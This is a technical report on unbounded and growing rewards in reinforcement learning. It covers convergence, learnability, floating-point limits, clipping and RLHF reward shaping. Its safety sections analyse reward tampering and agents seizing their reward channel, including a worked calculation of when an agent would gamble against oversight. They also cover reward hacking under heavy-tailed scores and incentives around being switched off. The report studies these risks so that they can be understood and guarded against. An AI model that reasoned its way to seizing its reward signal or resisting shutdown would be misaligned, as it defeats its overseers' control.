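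Value iteration still works here, but it converges more slowly than it normally would with γ = 0.8. After k updates from a guess of 0, the error at h_n is J(h_n) × 0.9^k. The standard formula with γ = 0.8 gives a lookahead of 21 steps to capture 99% of the remaining value, but 21 steps still miss 11% of it, and the agent needs 44 steps to reach 99%.

The Bellman equation also no longer has a unique solution. If we add Kγ^(−n) to J at every prefix whose first action is b, where K is a large number, the equation still holds from the first step onwards, since γ × Kγ^(−(n+1)) = Kγ^(−n). At the empty prefix, b now looks better than a by nearly K, although choosing b first loses 0.9 in utility. The false solution resembles a price bubble, in which people pay today's price only because they expect a higher one tomorrow. With bounded rewards, an algorithm can discard such solutions because they are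 unbounded, but here the true J is unbounded too.

If a utility is not continuous, an agent can fail even when it knows the correct values. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever chooses b and 0 otherwise. The reward for first choosing b at step t is then γ^(−(t−1)). Waiting one more step loses nothing, so both actions always have the same value. An agent that breaks ties in favour of a will choose a forever and get 0 instead of 1, even though it takes a highest-valued action at every step. This cannot happen with a continuous utility. If no action lowers the highest achievable expected utility, the agent can fall short only by as much as the remaining steps can still change the utility, and that amount shrinks to zero.

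### Measuring values relative to their growth

Economists regularly encounter unbounded rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a growth model whose reward is the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The survey recommends dividing all errors by a weight that grows at least as fast as the values. In the growth model, the weight 1 + |log k| is enough, where k is the stock of capital.

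In *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, Toda (2023) credits Lippman and Wessels with developing this method in the 1970s. Lippman's *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* shows that the Bellman equation still yields an optimal policy if there is a limit on how fast rewards and states can grow.

To see how it works, give each prefix a positive weight κ(h_n) and let j(h_n) = J(h_n)/κ(h_n). Dividing the Bellman equation by κ(h_n) gives

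j(h_n) = max over actions of E[r(h_(n+1))/κ(h_n) + γ (κ(h_(n+1))/κ(h_n)) j(h_(n+1))].

This equation has the same form as before, with r/κ as the reward and γ times the weight's growth factor as the discount. If the new rewards are bounded and the new discount never exceeds some c < 1, each update multiplies weighted errors by at most c. The equation then has only one solution whose weighted size is finite.

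In the β example, let κ(h_n) = (β/γ)^n. The reward for an a after h_n is β(β/γ)^n, and dividing it by the weight leaves β. The new discount is

γ × (β/γ) = β.

The rescaled problem gives a reward of β for every a and discounts by β, whatever γ was, so β is the real discount and γ was only a choice of units. Rescaling also rules out the false solution, because its extra term Kγ^(−n) becomes Kβ^(−n) after division, which makes its weighted size infinite.

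Using weights works for no more utilities than choosing a better discount factor would. Suppose the rewards never exceed M times the weight and the new discount never exceeds c. The weight after n steps is then at most κ(h_0)(c/γ)^n, so the next reward adds at most Mκ(h_0)c^n to utility. Dividing this contribution by c^n instead of γ^n gives a bounded reward with discount factor c. Conversely, if a utility has bounded rewards at discount factor c, the weights (c/γ)^n are suitable. So there is a contraction with factor c, for some choice of rewards and weights, exactly when D(h_n) ≤ Cc^n for some constant C.

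For the 1/i² utility, this is impossible for every c below 1. The natural weight is the stakes D(h_n)/γ^n, which makes the new discount D(h_(n+1))/D(h_n), or about n/(n+1). This discount approaches 1, reaching 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. Value iteration still converges at every prefix, but after k updates the error at the initial prefix is about 1/k instead of a constant times c^k.

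**Weights that depend on the state**

An update can be a contraction under some weights but not others. In the alternating environment described earlier, with discount factors 2 and 1/4, one update can double the error in the first state, although two updates together halve it. The rescaling that made both factors about 0.71 is equivalent to weighting the first state by 1 and the second by about 0.35. With these weights, every update shrinks the error. The conditions in Lippman's theorem guarantee a contraction only after some number N of updates. In *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, van Nunen and Wessels (1978) made a similar improvement by finding weaker conditions that guarantee a contraction at every update.

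Toda objects that the usual conditions still limit the weight's fastest growth, which is unrealistic for an economy that switches between expansions and recessions. His theorem limits the average growth instead. Suppose γ = 0.9, the weight grows by 20% in each expansion period and shrinks by 10% in each recession period, and a fair coin decides the next period's state. Then γ times the weight's growth factor is 1.08 in an expansion and 0.81 in a recession, so the usual condition fails, but the average is 0.945 and errors eventually shrink at that rate. The average depends on the environment's probabilities, so it helps a planner who knows them but not a designer who wants one reward function to work everywhere. In an endless expansion, which has probability zero, the weight would grow faster than the discount shrinks.

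### Learnability does not require bounded rewards

Yang and colleagues study which goals an agent can learn when it knows the utility but not the transition probabilities. They call a goal PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. The agent observes the state and can return to the starting state at any time.

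They prove that every uniformly continuous utility is PAC-learnable. The proof never uses discounted rewards:

1. Choose a horizon H such that histories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε/3 of each other.
2. Continue every prefix of H steps in some fixed, arbitrary way, and record the utility of the resulting history.
3. Treat each prefix as a separate state. Give no reward before step H, and the recorded utility at step H.
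4. Run a known algorithm for learning to maximise a sum of rewards over H steps, with a tolerance of ε/3.

The printed proof uses ε/2, which is slightly too large. It should use ε/3, because three errors of that size can add up: the learner's policy can fall short of its recorded value, the best policy can exceed its recorded value, and the learning algorithm can add its own error. The correction doesn't affect the theorem.

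The theorem covers the 1/i² utility because continuous utilities on finite alphabets are uniformly continuous. The algorithm receives a single undiscounted number within the range of U, so it never receives the growing rewards. A goal with growing rewards can therefore be learnable in this sense, although some are not, such as avoiding disaster forever in the earlier two-room example.

In a second theorem, Yang and colleagues prove that every computable utility is PAC-learnable with a limited amount of computation. A utility is computable if a program can read the history step by step and, for every n, print an approximation within 2^(−n) after finitely many steps. The 1/i² utility is computable because a program can add up the contributions of the first 2^n steps, and the rest add less than 2^(−n). To find H, their learning algorithm runs the program on all prefixes of length 1, then 2,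 then 3 and so on, and stops at the first length for which the program never reads past the prefix.

Some computable utility functions need growing rewards, and bounded rewards do not guarantee that a utility function is computable. For example, given a numbered list of all computer programs, a utility function could add 2^(−i) for an a at step i if the i-th program eventually halts, and nothing otherwise. At γ = 1/2, the reward for each a is 1/2 or 0, but no program can compute this utility function, because that would solve the halting problem. The first theorem still applies, since it assumes that the agent can look up the utility of any history.

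Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the history abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, has utility 0 and every other history has utility 1. The spread stays at 1 along this history, so the rewards must grow under every discount schedule. A policy with unlimited memory could produce this history, which Yang and colleagues overlook when they write that all policies are equally good. But in a finite environment, any policy that depends only on the current state has probability zero of producing the history, so a learner can return any such policy without taking samples.

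### How far ahead to plan

The horizon H depends on how fast the spread shrinks and on the tolerance. If the agent plans until the spread is no larger than the tolerance, the steps needed are:

| Tolerance | Spread 1/n | Spread 0.99^n | Spread 0.9^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 230 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 44 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 917 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,375 | 132 |

With a tolerance of 0.0001, a planner must look about 11 times as many steps ahead for the slowly fading utility as for the one that fades like 0.99^n, but with a tolerance of 0.01 it needs fewer than a quarter as many. The two spreads cross after about 643 steps, when both are near 0.0016. Whether a utility has bounded rewards thus depends on steps beyond those a planner with a coarse tolerance examines.

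The number of prefixes an algorithm may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 4^H prefixes of length H, or about 10^60 when H is 100. Yang and colleagues require the number of samples to be finite, but not small enough to be practical. If the utility is a sum of separate contributions from each step, an algorithm can use the current state and the step number instead of the prefix. For 100 steps in an environment with 50 states, it then needs only 5,000 values.

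### Large numbers on a computer

A computer stores rewards with limited range and precision. For "never choose b", the penalty γ^(−(t−1)) exceeds the largest number in the common floating-point formats at these steps:

| Format | Largest number | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 65,504 | 107 | 1,105 |
| 32-bit | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 844 | 8,829 |
| 64-bit | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 6,738 | 70,624 |

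Dropping the discount prevents overflow but can cause rounding errors. If an agent with the 1/i² utility always chooses a, its running total lies between 1 and 2, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^(−23) apart. Adding less than half that gap leaves the total unchanged. Since 1/4096² is exactly 2^(−24), every reward after step 4,096 is rounded away. The lost rewards add up to only about 0.00024, but after that step a program that compares totals can no longer distinguish a from b.

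Growing rewards also distort training when one neural network predicts the remaining return at every step. Networks usually learn by reducing the average squared error. In the β example at γ = 0.8, suppose the network's predictions are 1% too high both at the start and after 100 steps. The squared error after 100 steps is about 17 billion times as large, so training almost exclusively reduces that later error. In units of utility, though, the early error is 0.09 and the late one about 0.000002. Random rewards cause the same problem, because noise that is negligible in utility becomes very large after division by γ^(t−1). Dividing the predictions by (β/γ)^n, as in the weighted norm, puts the errors at all steps on a comparable scale.

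### Clipping and normalisation

Early deep reinforcement learning systems often clipped rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Tessler and Mannor cite work on Atari games by Mnih and colleagues (2015) as an example. They point out that clipping, like changing the discount factor, changes the task.

In the β example at γ = 0.8, the rewards for a exceed 1 from step 2 onwards, so clipping makes them all equal to 1. The best policy is still to choose a forever, but the agent now gets some trades wrong. Suppose it can give up one a now for two a's, five and six steps later. The two later a's are worth 0.9^5 + 0.9^6 ≈ 1.12 times as much utility as the one it gives up, so it should accept. After clipping, they are worth only 0.8^5 + 0.8^6 ≈ 0.59 times as much, so it refuses. Before clipping, the choice of γ didn't affect the agent's preferences because the growing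 rewards compensated for it, but with clipped rewards the agent discounts by 0.8 per step instead of 0.9.

For "never choose b", clipping turns the growing penalty into a constant one, and the return for a first b at step t changes from −1 to −γ^(t−1). At γ = 0.9, a first b at step 101 lowers the return by less than 0.00003. The agent therefore prefers a certain b at step 101 to a 1 in 30,000 chance of a b at step 1, even though the certain b lowers the original utility by 1.

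The clipped penalty is equivalent to a rule that may expire. Littman and colleagues (2017) proposed a version of temporal logic in which "always" and "eventually" expire with a fixed probability at every step. If "always not b" expires with probability 0.1, a first b at step t breaks the rule only if the rule is still in force after the previous t − 1 steps, which has probability 0.9^(t−1). Yang and colleagues prove that goals in this logic are learnable. Their proof shows that the spread after H steps is at most (1 − p)^H, where p is the product of the formula's expiration probabilities, so these goals also have bounded rewards at γ = 1 − p. With two nested operators that each expire with probability 0.01, p is 0.0001 and γ is 0.9999.

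Other methods rescale rewards instead of cutting them off. Pop-Art, a method from 2016, divides a network's target values by a running estimate of their size, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when the scale changes. Dividing everything by one positive number does not change the goal, but it cannot remove growth within a single history. A scale that suits a reward of 117,000 at step 101 reduces the reward of 0.9 at step 1 to nearly zero. To remove this growth, the scale must depend on the step, as the weight κ does.

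### Learning a substitute reward

Tessler and Mannor tried to keep both the original goal and a low discount factor γ. They consider tasks with a known number of steps T, where the goal is to maximise the undiscounted total reward. Deep learning algorithms are often unstable when γ is close to 1, so practitioners train with a lower γ and may get a policy for a different goal. In one of their examples, going left earns 0.5 twice, and going right earns 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but a discounting agent goes left if γ is below 1/3.

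They correct this with two substitute rewards. The first divides each step's reward by that step's discount, as Armstrong does, so that the discounted sum equals the original total for every history. At γ = 0.2, the 2 becomes 10 and the second 0.5 becomes 2.5, and the discounted sums are again 2 and 1. The second substitute adds (1−γ) times the best expected total from the next state onwards to each step's reward. It grows much less, but the designer must know the optimal values to use it, and it guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same.

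In practice, their algorithm learns the substitute by training a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. It trains the network on pairs of recorded trajectories so that the trajectory with the higher original total also gets the higher discounted total. The agent learns to maximise the network's rewards at the same time. The printed training formula has the wrong sign, since minimising it would favour the worse trajectory.

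The existence proof does not fully cover this procedure, because the proof is about complete trajectories, while the training compares pieces that may start at different steps. Dividing by γ^t can put such pieces in the wrong order. At γ = 0.9, a piece that starts at step 100 with a single reward of 1 gets a substitute total of about 37,600, while a piece that starts at step 0 with an immediate reward of 2 gets 2.

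The main experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with T = 1,000. Tessler and Mannor trained a standard algorithm called TD3 with and without the learned reward, at eight discount factors and with five random seeds for each. They included the remaining time in the state, and trained the reward network on pieces of up to 100 steps. The original, undiscounted totals of the resulting policies were:

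| γ | TD3, average | With learned reward, average | TD3, best seed | With learned reward, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 | 541 | 1,754 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 | 612 | 1,140 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 | 874 | 3,071 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 | 2,755 | 3,572 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 | 3,015 | 3,622 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 | 3,536 | 3,579 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 | 3,215 | 3,228 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 | 2,682 | 1,771 |

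The learned reward helped most at γ = 0.97, where it more than tripled the average. Both methods did best at γ = 0.99, where Tessler and Mannor report a gain of about 6%. The standard deviations across seeds were 246 and 141, so five seeds are too few to establish a difference there. At γ = 1 the learned reward did not help, which fits their view that the failure there is due to unstable training, not the wrong goal.

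The exact substitute would have to grow by a factor of about 23,000 over the 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, and by about 5 × 10^45 at γ = 0.9, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. A network trained on short pieces is unlikely to reproduce such growth, which may be one reason performance at γ = 0.9 remained poor.

### Finite episodes without a discount

Training a language model on complete responses avoids these problems, because each response ends. The 2026 analysis by Dong, Yu and Poupart mentioned earlier uses undiscounted sums over finite responses. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in 2025, with group relative policy optimization, which also needs no discount. This method scores several complete responses to the same prompt, subtracts the average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. A discount would be harmful for long responses,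 because at γ = 0.99 a reward at the end of 10,000 tokens would be multiplied by about 2 × 10^(−44) when valued at the first token.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the goal slightly. If a correct response scores 1 and any other scores 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1 for a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and 0.5 for one it answers correctly half the time. The same small increase in the probability of success therefore counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. The ranking of responses to any single prompt stays the same, but the scale c differs between prompts, and the strict sense of representation requires one scale for all environments.

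## What bounded rewards do for safety arguments

"Bounded" can describe an agent's utility function or its rewards, and one can be bounded without the other. For example, an agent that must never choose b has a utility of 0 or 1, but its penalties grow without limit under every discount schedule. A bounded utility function is enough to ensure that expected utility exists. Limits on how much the distant future matters and how much an agent can gain from a corrupted reward signal also depend on the rewards. The agent's attitude to its own termination depends on the running estimate the designer used to compute the rewards.

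### Expected utility has to exist

An agent can compare policies by expected utility only if the expectations exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined when the agent has very broad beliefs and an unbounded utility, in the following sense. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a program can simulate, and a computable rule gives a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. AIXI's weights, 2 to the minus the program's length, meet this condition. The utility depends on the agent's observations, and there is a program that, for every number m, can certify from some initial sequence of observations that the utility will be at least m. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

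The proof uses the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. For every computable function f, the largest number printed by any of the first n programs in a standard list exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Each of these largest numbers can be turned into an environment that ignores the agent's actions and produces observations worth at least that much utility. The probability of the nth environment has a computable positive lower bound, so the utility exceeds the reciprocal of that bound for infinitely many n. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the sum of probability times utility, so the sum has no finite value. Because the environments ignore the agent's actions, these terms appear in the expected utility of every policy.

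For example, let the utility be t if a light first flashes at step t, and 0 if it never flashes. A program of a few hundred bits has a weight of 2 to the minus a few hundred, but it can wait far more than 10^1000 steps before the flash. The expected utility is infinite for every policy, even after a million steps without a flash, because the theorem applies after any prefix that leaves the utility unbounded. Replacing t with 1 − 1/t keeps every expected utility between 0 and 1, although the reward for the first flash still grows without limit as t increases. If the agent controls the flash, an optimal policy may still not exist, as in Mennen's example.

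Bounded discounted rewards also guarantee that expected utility exists, because their returns are bounded, but the argument does not need them. Growing rewards that add up to a bounded utility work equally well, provided that the running estimates behind them stay within the range of U. Otherwise the sum of the expected rewards can differ from the expected sum. Suppose a fair coin is flipped at every step, and the running estimate is 2^n just after step n if the first tails came at that step, and 0 at all other times. The estimate settles at 0 along every history, so every return is 0. But after n steps the estimate is 2^n with probability 2^(−n), so its expected value is 1. An agent that adds up expected discounted rewards one step at a time would therefore value this game at 1. Using the midpoint, the expected utility under a baseline or the lowest utility still possible as the running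 estimate avoids this problem, because all three stay within the range of U.

According to de Blanc, the weakest assumption is that utility depends only on observations, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Defining utility on the world instead does not avoid the problem. Turning such a utility into one over histories requires averaging over unseen worlds, and that average can diverge for the same reason if the original utility is unbounded.

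### How much the distant future can matter

If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. Events after step 1,000 can change a return by at most 200 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.0086. An agent that maximizes expected return would therefore not give up 0.01 of reward at its first step for complete control over everything after step 1,000. This supports the safety argument that an agent that values the distant future so little has little reason to sacrifice anything now to gain power for later.

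The limit applies to how much near-term reward the agent will give up for the distant future. It doesn't constrain the agent when pursuing distant rewards requires no such sacrifice. If the rewards of the first 1,000 steps are the same whatever the agent does, its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.0086, and it will plan for that as carefully as for anything else. The limit is also measured from the agent's current step. At step 1,000 the next reward again counts in full, so the agent then cares about step 1,100 as much as it cared about step 100 at the start. It can therefore continue indefinitely with a scheme that yields reward every few hundred steps.

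Growing rewards remove even this limited protection. The table shows how much of the original range of utility is still open after 1,000 steps, for five agents that all have γ = 0.99:

| Utility | Largest rewards at γ = 0.99 | Share of the range still open |
|---|---|---|
| Each step adds its discounted reward, freely chosen between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.0043% |
| 0.9^i for an a at step i | 0.9, then shrinking | less than 10^(−43)% |
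| 1/i² for an a at step i | no limit | 0.06% |
| 0.999^i for an a at step i | no limit, about 8,500 at step 1,001 | 37% |
| 1 for never choosing b, otherwise 0 | no limit | 100%, if there has been no b |

So γ alone does not show how far ahead an agent looks. Together with a bound on the rewards, it gives an upper bound on the influence of later events, although the actual influence can be much smaller, as in the second row. A bounded utility alone gives no such upper bound, as the last row shows. A designer who wants to argue that an agent is short-sighted should therefore calculate the spread directly, since it is the same for every choice of γ and every reward function that represents U.

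### What the reward channel can carry

A reward function represents U only if the agent receives the correct rewards. Many agents do not compute their own rewards and receive them as a signal, which can contain errors or which the agent might be able to influence. If the signal at step t is off by e_t, the agent's return is

U(h) + e_1 + γe_2 + γ²e_3 + …

The bound on U limits only the first term. The channel that carries rewards to the agent has to limit the rest. If that channel can carry any number, an agent that maximises the rewards it receives has an unbounded goal, even if the designer started from a utility between 0 and 1.

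Growing rewards make this worse because they need a channel with a wide range. In the β example with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, the correct reward for an a at step 101 is about 117,000. A channel that can carry this number at step 101 can usually carry it at step 1 too, where the discount does not reduce it and it is worth about 13,000 times the maximum utility of 9.

The designer could let the limit depend on the step. In this example, a receiver that rejects any reward below 0 or above 0.9 × (0.9/0.8)^(t−1) accepts every correct reward, and no signal can raise the return above 9. Clipping at a fixed value, by contrast, changes the goal. For "choose b at some time", a limit on each step does not bound the return. The correct reward for a first b at step t is γ^(−(t−1)), so a false signal could deliver that amount at every step and add 1 to the return each time. The receiver would have to track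 the discounted total and reject any reward that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1, much as Legg and Hutter's separate goal system limits the total reward.

Such a limit holds only while the receiver works as intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the reward function the designer intended from the implemented one, which is a physical object or a piece of code. An agent that maximises its observed reward may have an incentive to alter that code or its output, and a rule that rejects large rewards is part of the same code.

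Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an incentive can arise from learning itself. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like, and leave it to work out what they liked. The agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent, since no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of how the rewards reach it. The argument rests on assumptions about an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment. It does not depend on the size of the rewards, because even if the highest possible reward is 1, the agent can still try to receive 1 at every step forever.

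Bounded rewards limit the risk an agent will take to get control. Suppose that, at γ = 0.99, an agent expects a return of 60 if it behaves as intended. If it tries to seize a reward channel with a maximum of 1 per step, it gets 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails and people switch it off. It should try only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the channel can carry 10^9, a one-in-a-million chance of sending that number once is worth 1,000, so the agent should try. With no limit on the range, any positive chance of success outweighs any bounded loss. Oversight that usually works can therefore deter an agent with bounded rewards, unless the agent is confident of success.

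### Scores for complete responses

Researchers who train language models on complete responses also worry about unbounded rewards, but their reason is that a single score can be both very large and wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's responses, where P is the trained model's probability of a response and Q is the original model's.

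Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. In that case there are models with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For c = 10, the cost is as follows, where the original probability of a score above x is either x^(−3) or e^(−x):

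| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, tail x^(−3) | KL divergence, tail e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and about 10 in the other. With heavy tails, the penalty disappears as the threshold rises, because very high scores were already not that rare.

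If errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, a model can get an enormous average score while its true quality is no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. In the first case, better models can also get high scores, and they say the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

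They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each and, for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 units and the average score by only 0.019, calculated from the scores in the paper, although the paper gives 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

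A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many inputs, so its scores are always bounded. But as Kwa and colleagues note, the scores can still behave like heavy-tailed ones over any range that matters, so the size of the bound is important. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K can move the average of a score between 0 and M by at most M√(K/2). At the divergence of 0.0003 in the table, this limit is about 0.012 if M is 1, and about 12,000 if M is a million.

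A bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in this sense, but the researchers warn against two uses of a bound. If the developer applies a bounded function to the average score instead of to each response's score, the model soon gains almost nothing from a higher average. It then does best by reducing the divergence to nearly zero, with no improvement in quality. A bound also misrepresents the true goal if that goal has a heavy tail. For example, a trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

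Light tails don't guarantee good results either, because errors can depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality approaches 0 as selection favors higher scores. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the middling responses need smaller errors to reach a high score, but quality still stops improving.

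A follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), changes the penalty rather than the scores. It replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of some order above 1, which puts more weight on responses that the new model makes much more likely. For order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of P/Q over the new model's responses. In the heavy-tailed example above, it is about 11.5 for a threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 for a threshold of a million, so it grows with the threshold while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The paper proves that a limit on this divergence also limits the average score if the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as x^(−3).

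**A test of bounded scores**

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded scores in training. They recommend a reward that is bounded and that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the sigmoid function:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(score − reference score))).

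The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference, according to the reward model. By default they average it over ten reference responses, though one was enough in their tests.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table correct for the length of the responses, and 50% means no change:

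| Reward in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.00% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, bounded only from above | 47.56% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 |

Training on the original score ruined the model even though its score kept rising, and the clipped reward did no better. The clipped reward has a limit at any given moment, but that limit depends on the running mean and can rise with inflated scores, which may explain the failure. Averaging the weights of five reward models also worked, giving a win rate of 60.67% with no bound on the score.

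On a second dataset, the researchers compared PAR with the original score for four base models. With the original score, PPO collapsed on Llama3.1-8B and on Gemma2-9B, where the win rate fell to zero. PAR remained stable on both. Neither method collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Base. The benefit was also smaller with group relative policy optimization, which lacks PPO's critic, a network trained to predict returns. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that large rewards do much of their damage by destabilizing the critic's predictions. In support, they prove that if every reward has magnitude below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1−γ)². At their γ of 0.999 this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the results.

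The evidence comes mainly from language models acting as judges. For one model, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. The researchers also report that PAR hardly improves the best model reached during training. It mostly keeps performance high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

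PAR keeps the order of responses to a single prompt, but it can change the ranking of policies, so it does not strictly represent the original goal. Suppose one policy always scores 2 above the reference, while another scores 0 or 6 above it with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average on the original scores, 3 against 2, but after the sigmoid the first averages 0.88 and the second 0.75. This change is an improvement if very high scores are mostly errors, but it distorts the goal if they are accurate. Adding new reward terms carries a different risk because, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each extra shaping component gives the model something new to exploit.

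### Stopping the agent

So far, this report has assumed that histories are infinite. If someone can switch an agent off, or an accident can destroy it, some histories end, and the usual convention is that no more rewards follow. This is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step, so it matters where zero lies on the reward scale.

When every history is infinite, adding a constant c to each reward adds c/(1−γ) to every return and changes no preferences. If the agent stops after n steps, the return changes by c(1−γ^n)/(1−γ), which depends on n. At γ = 0.9, an agent that would receive 0.6 at every step expects a return of 6 from continuing and 0 from stopping at once. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return from continuing to −4, so the agent now prefers to stop.

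*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves two general versions of this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a non-zero value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. These results cover only certain death, and an agent with positive rewards will still accept some risk of death, as an example below shows.

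**The running estimate sets the value of dying**

A utility function U over infinite histories assigns no value to a history that ends, but rewards derived from U do. After the prefix h_n, the agent's discounted rewards sum to V(h_n) − V(h_0). If the constant V(h_0) is added to this sum, stopping after h_n scores exactly V(h_n). Reward functions that are equivalent on infinite histories can therefore assign different values to the agent's death.

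Take the halving utility, and suppose the agent has chosen a first. It can now die or continue along abab…, which is worth 2/3. Utilities from 1/2 to 1 are still possible. If the running estimate is the lowest utility still possible, dying is worth 1/2 and the agent continues. If it is the midpoint, dying is worth 3/4 and the agent chooses to die. If it is the highest utility still possible, dying is worth 1, as much as the best possible continuation. If it is the expected utility under a baseline policy, dying is worth as much as following the baseline forever.

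If the running estimate equals the highest expected utility the agent can achieve, the agent is indifferent between stopping and continuing optimally. This may appeal to a designer who wants an agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. But setting the estimate this way requires knowing the optimal values, and an agent that expects to make mistakes later would rather stop.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of changing the running estimate. If the designer corrects the first reward so that the return still equals U on infinite histories, the value of dying after n steps falls by cγ^n/(1−γ). With bounded rewards, some constant always makes every reward non-negative, so the agent never gains by dying. With growing rewards, it may be impossible to make every reward non-negative. For the goal "never choose b", non-negative rewards would have to add up to more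 along aaaa… than along any other history. At some step the agent would already have collected more than a history containing b may receive in total, and choosing b afterwards could not reduce that amount. Every reward function for this goal must therefore include negative rewards.

If the goal is never to choose b, the running estimate must approach 1 along aaaa…, so dying after many a's scores almost as much as perfect success. An agent with this goal has little reason to avoid being switched off, but it may also welcome destruction as a safe way never to choose b. If the goal is instead to choose b at some time, the estimate approaches 0 along aaaa…, so dying before the first b counts as almost complete failure.

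A designer who wants termination to reduce utility by a fixed amount K, whenever it happens, must record it in the history as an observation followed by empty steps. The spread then stays at K or more as long as termination is possible but avoidable, so the penalty at step t must grow like Kγ^(−(t−1)). If rewards are no larger than B in magnitude, termination after n steps can change utility by at most 2Bγ^n/(1−γ). Relative to the agent's next reward, however, this change can be just as large at every step.

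**Missing probability as death**

AIXI's beliefs include a possibility of death that nobody explicitly added. Some of the programs it considers print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can remove all of these programs, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that every policy has the same value as in an environment where the agent has the missing probability of entering a permanent state with zero reward.

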